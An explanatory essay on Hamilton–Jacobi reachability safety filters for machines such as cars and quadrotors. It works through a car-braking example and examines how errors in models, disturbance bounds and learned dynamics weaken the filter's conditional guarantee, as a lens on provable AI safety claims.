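# The conditional guarantees of reachability safety filters and what they show about provable AI safety

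## What a reachability safety filter computes and what it guarantees

A reachability safety filter is control software that sits between a machine's ordinary controller and its motors or brakes. It passes the controller's commands along while the machine can still avoid failure, and overrides them when failure is about to become unavoidable. It decides which to do by looking up a single number, the value of a function at the machine's current state. Engineers compute that function in advance using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. The method grew out of the theory of differential games, which Rufus Isaacs used to work out when a pursuer can catch an evader. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and the control of small quadrotors among its applications.

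Unlike an ordinary emergency brake, the filter comes with a theorem that the machine never fails under stated conditions, whatever the ordinary controller does. This holds even if that controller is a neural network whose workings nobody understands. The filter is therefore a natural point of comparison for "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals that would give AI systems in general a quantitative safety guarantee. But the theorem's conditions are claims about a physical machine, and mathematics alone cannot establish them.

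### The game behind the value function

A car 30 m from a wall and heading toward it at 20 m/s may already be unable to stop in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem of safety-critical control as the possibility that an action that breaks no rule now will lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. A safety check must therefore account for how the car moves as well as its distance from the wall.

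Engineers describe the machine by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and by a rule for how the state changes:

x' = f(x, u, d)

Here x' is the rate of change of the state, and u is the control, such as the action of the brakes or motors. The disturbance d covers everything else that affects the state, such as wind, a slope, another driver's choices, or a parameter whose exact value is unknown. The control must stay within a set U of actions the hardware can deliver, and the disturbance is assumed to stay within a set D, called the disturbance bound. The failure set consists of the states where a margin function l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, is zero or negative.

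Whether a state is safe then becomes a question about a game. One player, the controller, picks u to keep the smallest margin along the way as large as possible. The other, the disturbance, picks d to make that smallest margin as small as possible. The value function V is the outcome when both play their best, and it has a plain reading: V is the closest the machine comes to failure, from this state, if the control is as good and the disturbance as bad as the limits allow. In symbols, over a horizon that runs from time t to time T,

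V(x, t) = inf over γ, sup over u(·), of the minimum of l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ T

where γ is a strategy, a rule that turns the control signal into a disturbance signal. The theory allows only "nonanticipative" strategies, which can respond to the control at the same instant but never to a control that has not happened yet. Nobody supposes that the wind reacts to the brakes. As Bansal and colleagues explain, out of all the disturbances that the bound permits, one will happen to be the worst for the chosen control, and a guarantee has to survive that one.

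This way of splitting the information deliberately favours the disturbance slightly. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) would rather overestimate the dangerous region than underestimate it, so they favour the disturbance wherever the theory has to favour one side. This makes the results somewhat pessimistic. For example, if an engineer treats an uncertain mass as part of d, the analysis includes cases where the mass jumps from one instant to the next, which real masses do not do.

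The states with V at or below 0 form the backward reachable tube. From any of them the disturbance can force failure within the horizon. The word "tube" signals that failure at any moment counts; a "set" in the strict sense would count only failure at the final moment. (Mitchell and colleagues say "reachable set" for what most later writers call the tube.)

To compute V, engineers use an equation that rests on a simple observation. At any state, either the worst moment is now, in which case V equals the present margin l, or it still lies ahead, in which case V stays constant along the motion for as long as both players play their best. The rate at which the motion changes V under best play is the Hamiltonian,

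H(x, ∇V) = max over u in U, min over d in D, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

where ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V in each state variable. Putting the two cases together gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. V often has kinks where it has no gradient, so mathematicians interpret the equation in a weaker sense and call V its "viscosity solution".

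Mitchell and colleagues proved that the viscosity solution of an equation of this type describes the tube exactly. The solution is zero or negative at every state from which the disturbance can force failure, and positive at all others. The theorem requires the sets U and D to be closed and bounded. It also requires f to be bounded and not change too abruptly with the state, and the failure set to be described by a function l that meets the same two conditions. A standard game scores only the end of the motion, so a controller could avoid a failing score by driving into the failure set and out the other side before time ran out. Mitchell and colleagues prevented this by allowing the disturbance to freeze the motion, so that a car that has reached the wall stays there.

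A computer solves the equation backwards in time on a grid of states, starting with V equal to l everywhere. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes each backward step as adding H times the step length, then lowering any value above l to l. The program repeats this until it has covered the time horizon or the values stop changing. Every extra state variable multiplies the size of the grid, and Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, which is why many engineers now train neural networks to approximate V for systems with more variables.

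### A car closing on a wall

For a simple enough machine nobody needs a grid. Take a car at distance p from a wall, closing on it at speed v. The brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s², and a disturbance of at most 1 m/s², say a downhill slope with a tailwind, works against them. The state is the pair (p, v), and it changes as

p' = −v, v' = −u + d

with u at most 6 (throttle counts as negative u) and d between −1 and 1. The margin is the distance itself, l = p. Once the car has stopped, the brakes hold it, so v never drops below 0.

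Best play on both sides is easy to guess: full brakes against full disturbance. The car then slows at 6 − 1 = 5 m/s². It stops after v/5 seconds, having covered v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres. What remains is the smallest margin of the whole motion, so

V = p − v²/10

The guess needs checking, because V has to be the result of the best possible play and not just of one plausible plan. Along any motion of the car, V changes at the rate

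V' = p' − (v/5) v' = −v + (v/5)(u − d) = v (u − d − 5)/5

With the brakes fully on, u = 6 and V changes at the rate v(1 − d)/5, which is not negative for any permitted disturbance, so full braking keeps V from falling. Under the worst disturbance, d = 1 and the rate is v(u − 6)/5, which is not positive for any permitted control, so V cannot rise. Since V equals the remaining distance when the car stops, its initial value, p − v²/10, is the largest stopping distance from the obstacle that any control can guarantee.

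The formula also satisfies the stationary form of the equation, the one that applies when the horizon has no end and V no longer depends on time:

min { H(x, ∇V), l − V } = 0

The slopes of V are 1 in p and −v/5 in v. The best control is 6 and the worst disturbance is 1, so H = −v + (v/5)(6 − 1) = 0. The other term, l − V = v²/10, is never negative, so the smaller of the two is 0, as the equation requires. This second term is the braking distance, the amount by which the car's motion reduces its safety margin below its distance from the wall.

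Passing this test does not prove that a function is the right one, because the constant function V = −7 also passes. Its slopes are zero, so H = 0, and l − V = p + 7 is positive at every distance from the wall. This solution labels every state unsafe, which is cautious but useless. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, points out that the stationary equation need not have a unique solution, and that engineers get round this by discounting the future or by computing over a long but finite horizon. For the car, the right function follows from the argument about what each player can enforce.

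At 20 m/s, V reaches 0 when p = 400/10 = 40 m. Full braking has to begin slightly before that point, because in the worst case a car that brakes at exactly 40 m stops with its bumper touching the wall, and a margin of zero counts as failure. At 30 m/s the distance is 90 m. Derajić works the same example with no disturbance, where the braking distance is v² divided by twice the deceleration, or 33.3 m for this car at 20 m/s. Allowing for the disturbance adds 6.7 m.

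### The rule, and why any controller can sit behind it

Once V is computed, the basic filter passes the ordinary controller's command while V is above a small threshold ε. When V is at or below ε, the filter applies the fallback, which is the control that does most to raise V against the worst disturbance. For the car, the fallback is full braking. Wabersich and colleagues add that the filter should also step in when the hardware cannot carry out the command, and they use ε as a buffer against numerical error in V. With ε = 1 m, the car at 20 m/s would brake at 41 m.

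A filter with ε = 0 is called "least restrictive" because it acts only at the edge of the region from which the machine can still avoid failure. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, V is 20 m, and the filter allows the ordinary controller any action, including speeding up. If the controller keeps the speed constant and no disturbance acts, V falls by 20 m every second, so it reaches zero after one second and the filter takes over.

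The guarantee does not depend on the ordinary controller because V is computed from what the brakes could do, whatever the controller would have chosen. V also changes continuously as the car moves, so it cannot drop from 20 to −1 without passing through the threshold, where the fallback stops it from falling further. This holds whether the commands come from a hand-built controller, a trained network or a human driver. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) states the result in general form. A filter made up of a monitor that scores the situation, a fallback and a scheme for intervening keeps the machine safe for all time under every task policy, provided the machine starts from a state that the monitor certifies.

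Wabersich and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum balancing upright, with motor torque limited to 3 N·m. For the first six seconds, they sent each filter commands chosen to break the limits on angle and speed, with full torque one way, then the other, then back again. A crude filter, built on a small safe region derived from a simplified model, kept the pendulum within its limits but intervened a great deal. The reachability filter used a larger safe region and intervened less. Computing its value function on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on an ordinary laptop.

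The rule can make the car switch repeatedly between braking and cruising. Suppose the car reaches the threshold at 20 m/s with no disturbance acting. Full braking raises V at 4 m per second, so the filter returns control at once. The ordinary controller keeps cruising, V falls, and the filter brakes fully again. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, regard this jitter as unsuitable for real machines. They instead compute the set of all controls that keep the machine safe at a given state, then change the ordinary command only as much as needed to bring it into that set. Wabersich and colleagues also describe a cruder fix, which keeps the fallback on for a short fixed time once it has started. These filters make the override smoother, but their guarantee still comes from V.

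### The guarantee as one conditional sentence

The theorem, put as a claim about a machine, is a single sentence with six conditions. If

1. the model class (the equations, with their parameters and variables) contains the real system,
2. every disturbance stays within the bound D,
3. the state that the filter receives is the true state,
4. the computed V never errs on the unsafe side, that is, never exceeds the true V,
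5. the override acts in time and with the authority that the computation assumed, and
6. the failure set captures the harm that matters,

then a machine that starts with V above 0 never enters the failure set, whatever its ordinary controller commands.

For the car, the first condition means that distance and speed are the only state variables the equations need, so brake temperature, for example, must not matter. The second means that slope, wind and anything else the model leaves out must together add up to no more than 1 m/s². The third requires correct readings of both p and v. The fourth allows the computed value to be below p − v²/10, which only makes the car brake early, but never above it. The fifth requires the full 6 m/s² of braking from the moment V reaches the threshold until the car stops. For the sixth, the only harm in the problem is hitting the wall. A lorry following too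 closely does not appear in l, so a stop that avoids the wall but causes the lorry to hit the car counts as a complete success.

Researchers in the field state such conditions openly, though they rarely list all six together. Wabersich and colleagues assume throughout their article that the filter has direct measurements of the state at every moment, and in the first half they also assume that the engineer knows the dynamics perfectly. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving for the full set of assumptions under which the monitor is valid, including those about the dynamics, the disturbance set and the perception system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that in addition to a correct solution of the optimisation, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective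 actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. These additional requirements fall under conditions 3 and 5.

Condition 6 differs from the rest because people have to decide what counts as failure, including whether being hit from behind does. The other conditions are matters of fact, and an engineer can measure on a test track, for example, whether the brakes deliver 6 m/s². *Safety with Agency* (2025), which designs a filter for racing cars, defines failure as leaving the track or touching another vehicle, and suggests that the operating domain is a kind of "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers. That seems right for the failure set. It works less well for the available controls, which the paper also includes in the contract, because the tyres' grip doesn't depend on what the parties agree.

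### A true theorem and an uncertain machine

The conditional statement is true, and no event on a road can make it false. If the brakes fade and the car hits the wall, one of the theorem's conditions did not hold, so the theorem did not apply to that car on that day. A proof settles whether the theorem is valid, but someone still has to check whether its conditions hold for a given machine.

Mitchell and colleagues supported the theorem, the computation and the model with different kinds of evidence. They proved the theorem. They tested the computation on a collision game between two vehicles, in which the true boundary of the tube can be worked out by hand, and compared their program's answer with it at about 240,000 points. The largest error was roughly one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. This accuracy is impressive, but it does not establish condition 4, because their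 scheme is designed to give the closest answer and its errors can fall on either side of the boundary. The model treats aircraft as points flying level at constant speed, and checking whether it fits real aircraft required data. They drew on earlier studies of high-altitude traffic and then ran about 1,600 cases from the centre that controls the airspace over northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

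Those 1,600 cases are good evidence for using the method to raise alerts in that airspace, but even 16,000 would not be a proof. They also tested only detection. Human controllers resolved the conflicts, so the data don't show whether an automatic override would act in time. A quadrotor experiment that Bansal and colleagues describe needs similar care. The aircraft ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, without crashing. It was protected by a filter whose safety analysis treated it as a point mass, which is simpler than a real quadrotor. The flights suggest that the filter tolerated that simplification on those occasions, but the engineers had also added a mechanism that made the filter intervene when new observations cast doubt on the computed guarantee.

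### Outside the conditions, and past the horizon

If any of the six conditions does not hold, the theorem guarantees nothing, not even a slightly smaller margin, a low probability of failure, or a less severe crash. An engineer may be able to show some of those things by a separate argument with its own conditions, but V alone does not establish them.

The same goes for a machine that is already in the tube. When the car is 35 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, V = −5. Under the worst disturbance, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s even with full braking. With no disturbance, full braking stops it in 33.3 m, with 1.7 m to spare. Borquez and colleagues describe the tube as the states from which the system is guaranteed to fail despite the best control, but this is accurate only if the worst disturbance occurs. Being in the tube means that safety is no longer certain. The car should still brake,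 but the theorem offers no further guarantee. The value −5 means that, under the worst disturbance, the car would stop 5 m past the wall if the wall were not there. It is a poor measure of how badly the impact would harm a passenger.

Computing V over a finite horizon shows only whether the machine can avoid failure until time T. Suppose an engineer computes V for the car over two seconds. At 20 m/s, with full brakes against the worst disturbance, the car covers 30 m in that time, so the two-second value is p − 30 and a car at 31 m counts as safe. After two seconds, that car is 1 m from the wall, still moving at 10 m/s, and needs 10 m to stop. Derajić states more generally that the safe set for a finite horizon need not be one that the machine can stay inside after the horizon ends. Recomputing V as the car moves does not prevent the crash, because a filter with a two-second horizon starts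 to brake at 30 m, and the car then hits the wall whenever the worst disturbance occurs.

For the car, the difficulty disappears once the horizon is at least as long as the stopping time, which is four seconds at 20 m/s. Extending the horizon further doesn't change V, so the finite-horizon answer is also the infinite-horizon one. Engineers often rely on this in practice, running the backward computation until the values stop changing. But Derajić notes that a limit may not exist if the obstacles keep moving in ways that depend on time. If the limit does exist, the infinite-horizon V defines the largest region in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely, given exactly the dynamics, controls and disturbances used in the computation. A guarantee that the machine will never become unsafe requires this infinite-horizon version, and it is more demanding than a two-second guarantee because its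 conditions must hold indefinitely.

The car-and-wall example is useful for judging larger claims of provable safety because the whole proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the guarantee can fail only if one of the six conditions is false.

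## The model and the disturbance bound must contain the real system

The first condition of the theorem concerns the equations and the second concerns the disturbance, but the proof needs only one fact about the two together. At state x, under control u, the equations and the bound D allow a certain set of rates of change,

F(x, u) = { f(x, u, d) : d in D }

and the machine's actual rate of change has to lie in that set wherever the machine may go. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation under Measurement Noise*, write the Hamiltonian directly in terms of F:

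H(x, ∇V) = max over u in U, min over r in F(x, u), of ∇V · r

The disturbance no longer appears in this formula. If some d in D produces the same motion as a weak brake, the proof is the same whether an engineer treats the weak brake as a wrong equation or as a disturbance.

For the car at 20 m/s with the brakes fully on, F contains the pairs (−20, v') with v' anywhere from −7 to −5. These pairs form a short line segment in the plane of possible rates. A car that slows at 5.3 m/s² is on the segment, whether a slope or worn brake pads account for the missing 0.7, but a car that slows at 4.8 m/s² is not. A car whose "wall" is the back of a reversing lorry is also off the segment, because the distance shrinks faster than v and the model has no disturbance in the equation for p. A larger D extends the segment only in the v' direction, so it cannot help with the lorry. *Reachability-Based Safety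 Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same two-variable system as an example but adds the disturbance to the position equation, so its version could tolerate a slowly moving obstacle but not weak brakes.

*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Wang, Borquez and Bansal, 2024) proves the corresponding lemma for neural network models learned from data. If the gap between the learned dynamics and the true dynamics stays within its bound at every state, every state that the computation labels safe is safe. The lemma doesn't depend on how the engineer obtained the model or the bound.

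Inclusion is a stricter condition than safety requires. A car that slows at 8 m/s² also lies outside F, but it only stops early. Safety requires only that the fallback keep V from falling. However, an engineer would have to know the true dynamics to check that directly, and would then have already put them in the model.

### What a larger bound can absorb

An outside disturbance is the easy case. If a steeper road could add another 0.5 m/s², the engineer raises the bound from 1 to 1.5 m/s² and recomputes V.

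D can also account for a wrong parameter. Suppose the brakes deliver 5.4 m/s² where the model has 6. Under full braking, the car moves as if its brakes worked as modeled and an extra disturbance of 0.6 acted on it, so a bound of 1.6 covers both the brakes and the slope. This is somewhat wasteful, because weak brakes matter only while the car is braking, but the bound allows the extra disturbance at any time. Wang and colleagues avoid some of the waste by writing the model error as d₁(x) + d₂(x)u, so that part of it scales with the control. On a simulated pendulum, their method recovered more of the true safe set than a version with a fixed bound in place of the second term, at every training set size they tried.

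Missing state variables are harder to deal with. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the model leaves this out. Just after the override, the filter commands 6 m/s² of braking but the car isn't braking yet, so D needs a bound of at least 6 m/s² to cover the discrepancy. But with that bound, the disturbance in the game can cancel the brakes for the whole stop, and V becomes negative for every moving car. A model that includes the brake force as a third variable counts the lag only once per stop. At 20 m/s, that adds about 7 m to the 40 m stopping distance.

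Brake temperature is a milder case because its effect has a limit. If the brakes still deliver 5 m/s² when they are as hot as they will ever get, a bound of 2 covers the heat and the slope together, although the filter then treats every stop as a stop with hot brakes. But the engineer must have thought to test hot brakes, because a bound measured only with cold brakes does not cover them, however many stops the test included.

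Wang and colleagues tested two filters on a real TurtleBot 4 robot carrying a payload at constant speed inside a rectangular area. The first filter used a common three-variable model for such vehicles, which represents position and heading and assumes that the robot turns at the commanded rate. With this filter, the robot drove out of the area even though it had started from a state that the filter classed as safe. The team then added turn rate as a fourth variable and trained five neural networks on 120 short drives. A filter based on those networks made the robot turn earlier and kept it inside. The comparison includes only one drive with each filter, and it does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra variable, because the second filter also had a learned model and an allowance for model error.

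### How a small error grows during a stop

Now suppose the disturbance reaches 2 m/s², but the engineer assumed at most 1 m/s². The car slows at 4 m/s² instead of 5, so it needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. The filter still uses V = p − v²/10 and starts to brake 40 m from the wall, so the car hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) = 8.9 m/s.

The fall in V accounts for the missing distance. With u = 6 and d = 2, the rate of change of V derived earlier, v(u − d − 5)/5, is −v/5. At 20 m/s, the car therefore loses 4 m of margin per second with its brakes fully on, although the theorem guaranteed that V would not fall. Since v is the car's speed, V falls by 1 m for every 5 m travelled, or by 10 m over the full 50 m stop.

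If the disturbance exceeds its bound by e, the total loss over a stop from speed v is

e v² / (10 (5 − e))

At 20 m/s, an excess of 0.1 m/s² adds 0.8 m to the stopping distance, an excess of 0.5 m/s² adds 4.4 m and an excess of 2 m/s² adds 26.7 m. This added distance also grows with the square of the speed, so an excess of 1 m/s² adds 22.5 m at 30 m/s. The threshold ε that engineers add against numerical error gives a little protection. With ε = 1 m, the car can tolerate an excess of about 0.12 m/s² at 20 m/s and only 0.05 m/s² at 30 m/s.

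Checking V more often does not help once the stop has begun. The filter would detect V falling when it should hold steady, a clear sign that the disturbance has exceeded D, but the brakes are already fully on. The same sign half a second earlier would have been enough, because the car covers the missing 10 m in that time at a steady 20 m/s.

### A car filter with the wrong tyre grip

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements of this kind of error in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They trained one neural network to approximate V for a car model with eight state variables. One of the network's inputs is the friction coefficient, which is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load pressing it down. The same network can therefore supply V for a slippery road or a dry one without a new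 computation. Failure means that the car's centre of gravity leaves a corridor along the track. The controls are the rates at which the steering angle and the drive force change, so the model already accounts for much of the actuators' lag.

In simulation, the team independently varied the true grip of the road and the grip value given to the filter, each from 0.52 to 1.32, and ran 30 trials of each of the 81 combinations. They had deliberately tuned the ordinary controller badly, so that it demanded too much of the tyres and the car left the corridor without the filter.

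| True grip | Grip supplied to the filter | Trials in which the car left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | about 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

When the two values matched, the car completed all 30 trials at every grip. It stayed in the corridor when they differed by up to roughly 0.10, but failures rose steeply at larger differences. The model allows for disturbances to the car's rotation and sideways velocity, and this allowance may have compensated for the small errors, though the team did not test that explanation.

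Thirty trials per combination are enough to establish the steep rise but not the finer differences. The gap between 40% and 43%, for example, is a single trial. The edge of the safe band is also approximate, because 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The evidence from the nine matched combinations is stronger, with no failures in 270 trials. It also makes it unlikely that the network's approximation errors caused the failures elsewhere, since the same network worked whenever it had the right grip.

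If the assumed grip is too high, the filter fails because it overestimates the force the tyres can produce and steps in too late. It changed the controller's command in 60% of time steps at the highest assumed grip, against 92% at the lowest. On a road that is already slippery, overestimating grip is the more dangerous mistake (73% against 17% in the table). More surprisingly, assuming too little grip also causes failures, and at a true grip of 0.92 it does so about as often as assuming too much.

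Sahin and colleagues also tested the filter on a full-scale electric car, on a dry, closed test area with a grip of 0.92. A professional driver tried to leave the corridor while the filter was set to grip values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00. The car stayed inside every time, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s. All four values lie within the range where the simulated car also had no failures. The first simulated failures came at 0.72 and 1.12, which the team did not try on the real car. The drives therefore confirm that small errors in the grip value are harmless on one dry surface, but the steep rise in failures was seen only in simulation.

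Measurements from autonomous laps in the same car also revealed an unintended error in the model. Near the limit of grip, the car accelerated harder than the model predicted, by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction. Sahin and colleagues do not report whether the permitted disturbances cover a gap that large. If they don't, the inclusion was false on those laps, even though the car stayed in the corridor.

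### Why a pessimistic value is not enough

For the car and the wall, a pessimistic braking figure is safe. If the engineer enters 5 m/s² for brakes that deliver 6, the car brakes early and stops short of the wall, because weaker brakes are worse from every state. But if a lorry follows close behind and the engineer also counts a rear collision as a failure, a car that slows harder than the model predicts can fail too, so no single braking figure is cautious for both kinds of collision.

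The racing car is in the second situation because its corridor has an edge on each side. Sahin and colleagues explain that a filter with too low a grip value issues commands suited to a slippery road, and that on a better surface these commands can themselves take the car out of the corridor. This may be because the same steering turns the car more sharply than the filter predicts. They found a similar pattern in a separate test, where they trained one certificate only at a grip of 0.92 and ran it on roads with more grip. The car left the corridor in 33% of trials at a grip of 1.2 and 57% at 1.6, although more grip should make driving easier.

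Neither the inclusion's set of rates of change, F, at a grip of 0.72 nor the one at 0.92 contains the other. Lowering the grip value moves F, so it can lose rates that it contained before. Raising the bound on the disturbance enlarges F, so it keeps all of them.

Sahin and colleagues also tried a more cautious filter. It evaluates V at every grip within 10% of the estimate and uses the lowest value, so it treats a state as safe only if the state is safe at every grip in that band. The car never left the corridor with this filter. On tracks not used in training, it drove about 3% slower than with the ordinary filter at a grip of 0.92, and about 8% slower at 0.6. However, the team reports results only for cases where the estimate was exactly right, when the extra caution is least needed. The band is also about as wide as the error that the ordinary filter already tolerated.

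Taking the minimum of V has a further weakness, this time in the logic. Suppose that from some state, sharp steering saves the car on a slippery road and gentle steering saves it on a dry one, and that each fails on the other surface. V is positive at both grips, so the minimum is positive. But a filter that doesn't know which road it is on has no command that is sure to work. In symbols,

max over u of min over μ ≤ min over μ of max over u

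where μ is the grip. The theorem needs the left-hand side, in which one control has to work for every grip. The minimum over the band gives the right-hand side, which can be larger and therefore err on the unsafe side. To get a guarantee for unknown grip, the engineer has to make the grip part of the disturbance and solve the equation again.

### Where the bound comes from

In many projects an expert chooses D. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light, where drag and road friction are hard to model but an engineer can set upper and lower limits for them. He also warns against too much caution, since a car will brake unnecessarily if the engineer assumes far more drag than it ever meets. An advantage of an expert's bound is that other people can challenge it, because "at most 1 m/s² from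 slope and wind" is a claim about roads and weather. A bound is much harder to challenge when a network has learned the state variables and the disturbance no longer has physical units.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues learn the bound from the machine's own behaviour. They assume that whatever the model leaves out is a fixed but unknown function d(x) of the state. While the machine runs, it records its state, its command and the state's rate of change. Subtracting the model's predicted rate of change from the recorded one gives a noisy measurement of d at that state. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, uses these measurements to estimate d at every state, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from it. The disturbance bound D(x) is an interval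 around the estimate, wide enough to contain d(x) with a chosen probability. The computation of V uses this interval in place of a constant bound.

The same paper shows that the bound needs to be right only along one contour of V. A machine in the region where V is at least α can leave it only by crossing the contour V = α. If D(x) contains the true disturbance at every state on that contour, the fallback can keep the machine in the region, even if D(x) is wrong elsewhere. For the car, a disturbance within 1 m/s² along the curve p = 10 + v²/10 would be enough, provided the filter brakes at V = 10 instead of V = 0. This condition is much weaker than requiring D(x) to contain the disturbance at every state, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which contour, if any, satisfies it.

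The probabilities also apply to single states, so an interval that is right with 95% probability at one state is less likely to be right along a whole contour. If 100 states were independent, the chance that all 100 intervals are right would be 0.6%. Neighbouring states are closely correlated in a Gaussian process, so the real probability is higher, but still below 95%. Mathematicians have derived error bounds that hold over a whole region, but these require further assumptions about the unknown function. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli combine Gaussian process models with a backup policy for a learning agent and claim a provable lower bound on safety for systems with unknown dynamics.

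Wang and colleagues use a simpler method, training five networks on the same data and setting the bound at three standard deviations of the networks' predictions. With 300 training samples of the simulated pendulum, the resulting safe set lay entirely inside the true one, while a set computed from the average prediction alone did not. They could check this only because they knew the pendulum's equations. Networks trained on the same data can have similar errors, so their predictions can differ little even when they are wrong, and the bound can be too small. Wang and colleagues call the measure heuristic and acknowledge that it may not reflect the actual errors.

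Bajelani and colleagues do without a fitted model and bound the Hamiltonian straight from the recorded data. Each record i contains a measured state xᵢ, a control uᵢ and a measured rate of change rᵢ. The method needs to know how fast the state would change somewhere else, at x, under the same control. The answer must lie within a ball around rᵢ of radius

Lₓ(|x − xᵢ| + σₓ) + 2 L_d d̄ + σᵣ

Here Lₓ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another, and L_d is the corresponding constant for the disturbance. The disturbance has size at most d̄, and the errors in the measured state and rate are at most σₓ and σᵣ. For each record, the method finds the point in the ball that is worst for safety, then picks the record whose worst point is best. If the constants are right, the result never exceeds the true Hamiltonian, so the computed V never exceeds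 the true V, and every state labelled safe is safe. This guarantee is certain, while the Gaussian process gives a probabilistic one.

Suppose the car has perfect sensors, a single brake test on record, and a disturbance of at most 1 m/s², so that L_d = 1 and d̄ = 1. The term 2 L_d d̄ is then 2 m/s², because the disturbance may have helped the brakes during the test and may work against them next time. If the car slowed at 6 m/s² in a test at the relevant speed, the method guarantees a deceleration of 6 − 2 = 4 m/s², and at 20 m/s the filter brakes 50 m from the wall. If a headwind helped and the car slowed at 7 m/s², the method guarantees 5 m/s², which is the car's true worst case, and the braking distance is 40 m. Bajelani and colleagues prove more generally that, with noise-free data and a disturbance that simply adds to the dynamics, the method recovers the exact answer if the records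 are dense enough and include the best control together with the most helpful disturbance. In their simulation of a system much like the car, 500 short runs were enough.

Because the method uses the most favourable record, it is very sensitive to errors in the disturbance bound. Suppose again that the true limit is 2 m/s² and the engineer enters 1. In one of the tests, the wind adds the full 2 to the braking and the car slows at 8. The method subtracts 2 and guarantees 6, so the filter doesn't brake until the car is 33.3 m from the wall. When the wind reverses, the car slows at only 4 and hits the wall at 11.5 m/s, compared with 8.9 m/s for the hand-written model with the same mistake.

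### What finite data can establish

The constants in that formula raise an objection that applies to all bounds learned from data. Suppose an engineer has tested the brakes at 10, 15, 20 and 25 m/s. A fault in the anti-lock system could weaken them at 22 m/s, and none of those tests would reveal it. However many speeds the engineer tests, it would still be possible for brakes to pass every test and fail at a speed between two of them. A finite set of measurements can therefore support a worst-case bound only with an assumption about the conditions that were not measured.

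A Lipschitz constant is such an assumption. If the deceleration can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, then the brakes cannot be more than 0.25 m/s² weaker at any speed between 10 and 25 m/s than in the nearest test, which is at most 2.5 m/s away. But the tests cannot establish the figure of 0.1. They only measure how much the deceleration changed from one tested speed to the next, and it may change faster in between, so they give a lower bound on the constant when the proof needs an upper bound. Noise and disturbances raise the same problem, since the largest value recorded so far may not be the largest possible. With a Gaussian process, the assumption is the choice of covariance function, which determines how similar d should be at neighbouring states.

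The same problem recurs in the simulations by Bajelani and colleagues. Their second example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The method treats the aircraft's equations as unknown, yet the Lipschitz constants come from differentiating them. That is a fair way to test the mathematics, but an engineer with a real aircraft and no equations would have to find the constants some other way. When sensors record only the state, the method also has to estimate the rate of change from successive readings, which requires a limit on the rate itself. The formula for the estimation error leaves out higher-order terms, so Bajelani and colleagues advise overestimating the constants.

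Defenders of these methods can correctly answer that the assumptions are much weaker than a full model. One Lipschitz constant is compatible with many different brakes, including ones that no engineer would have thought to model. Unlike with the tyre grip, a pessimistic value is always safe, because a larger constant gives larger balls that contain the smaller ones. An engineer who is unsure of the constant can double it and lose only performance.

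They can add that the assumptions can be tested. If two records lie close together but their rates of change differ by more than the constants allow, at least one of the constants is wrong. This too is correct, but while a violation refutes the bound, finding no violations doesn't prove it. Testing is most useful while the machine is running, when detecting a violation can still change what the filter does.

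Fisac and colleagues built their filter on this idea. In one of the quadrotor flights described earlier, they switched on a fan that the aircraft had not encountered before. Without a check on the disturbance bound, the aircraft could hit the ground even under a fallback designed for worst-case disturbances. With the check, the filter detected that the measurements no longer fitted the bound and kept the aircraft away from the region where the model had become unreliable.

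A check of this kind still has to look slightly into the future, and for that it needs a Lipschitz constant of its own. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the disturbance is currently inside its bound by a margin m, it will stay inside for at least

m / ((L_d + L_D) C)

seconds, where L_d now limits how fast the disturbance changes with the state, L_D does the same for the bound, and C is the fastest rate at which the state can change. Suppose the car's disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside a constant bound and can change by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre of road. At 20 m/s, the assurance lasts a little over two seconds, and the car needs four to stop.

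### The price of a wide bound

The obvious response to all this uncertainty is to choose a very large D. For the car, the cost is easy to calculate.

| Assumed limit on the disturbance (m/s²) | Braking starts, at 20 m/s | Braking starts, at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 90 m |
| 2 | 50 m | 112.5 m |
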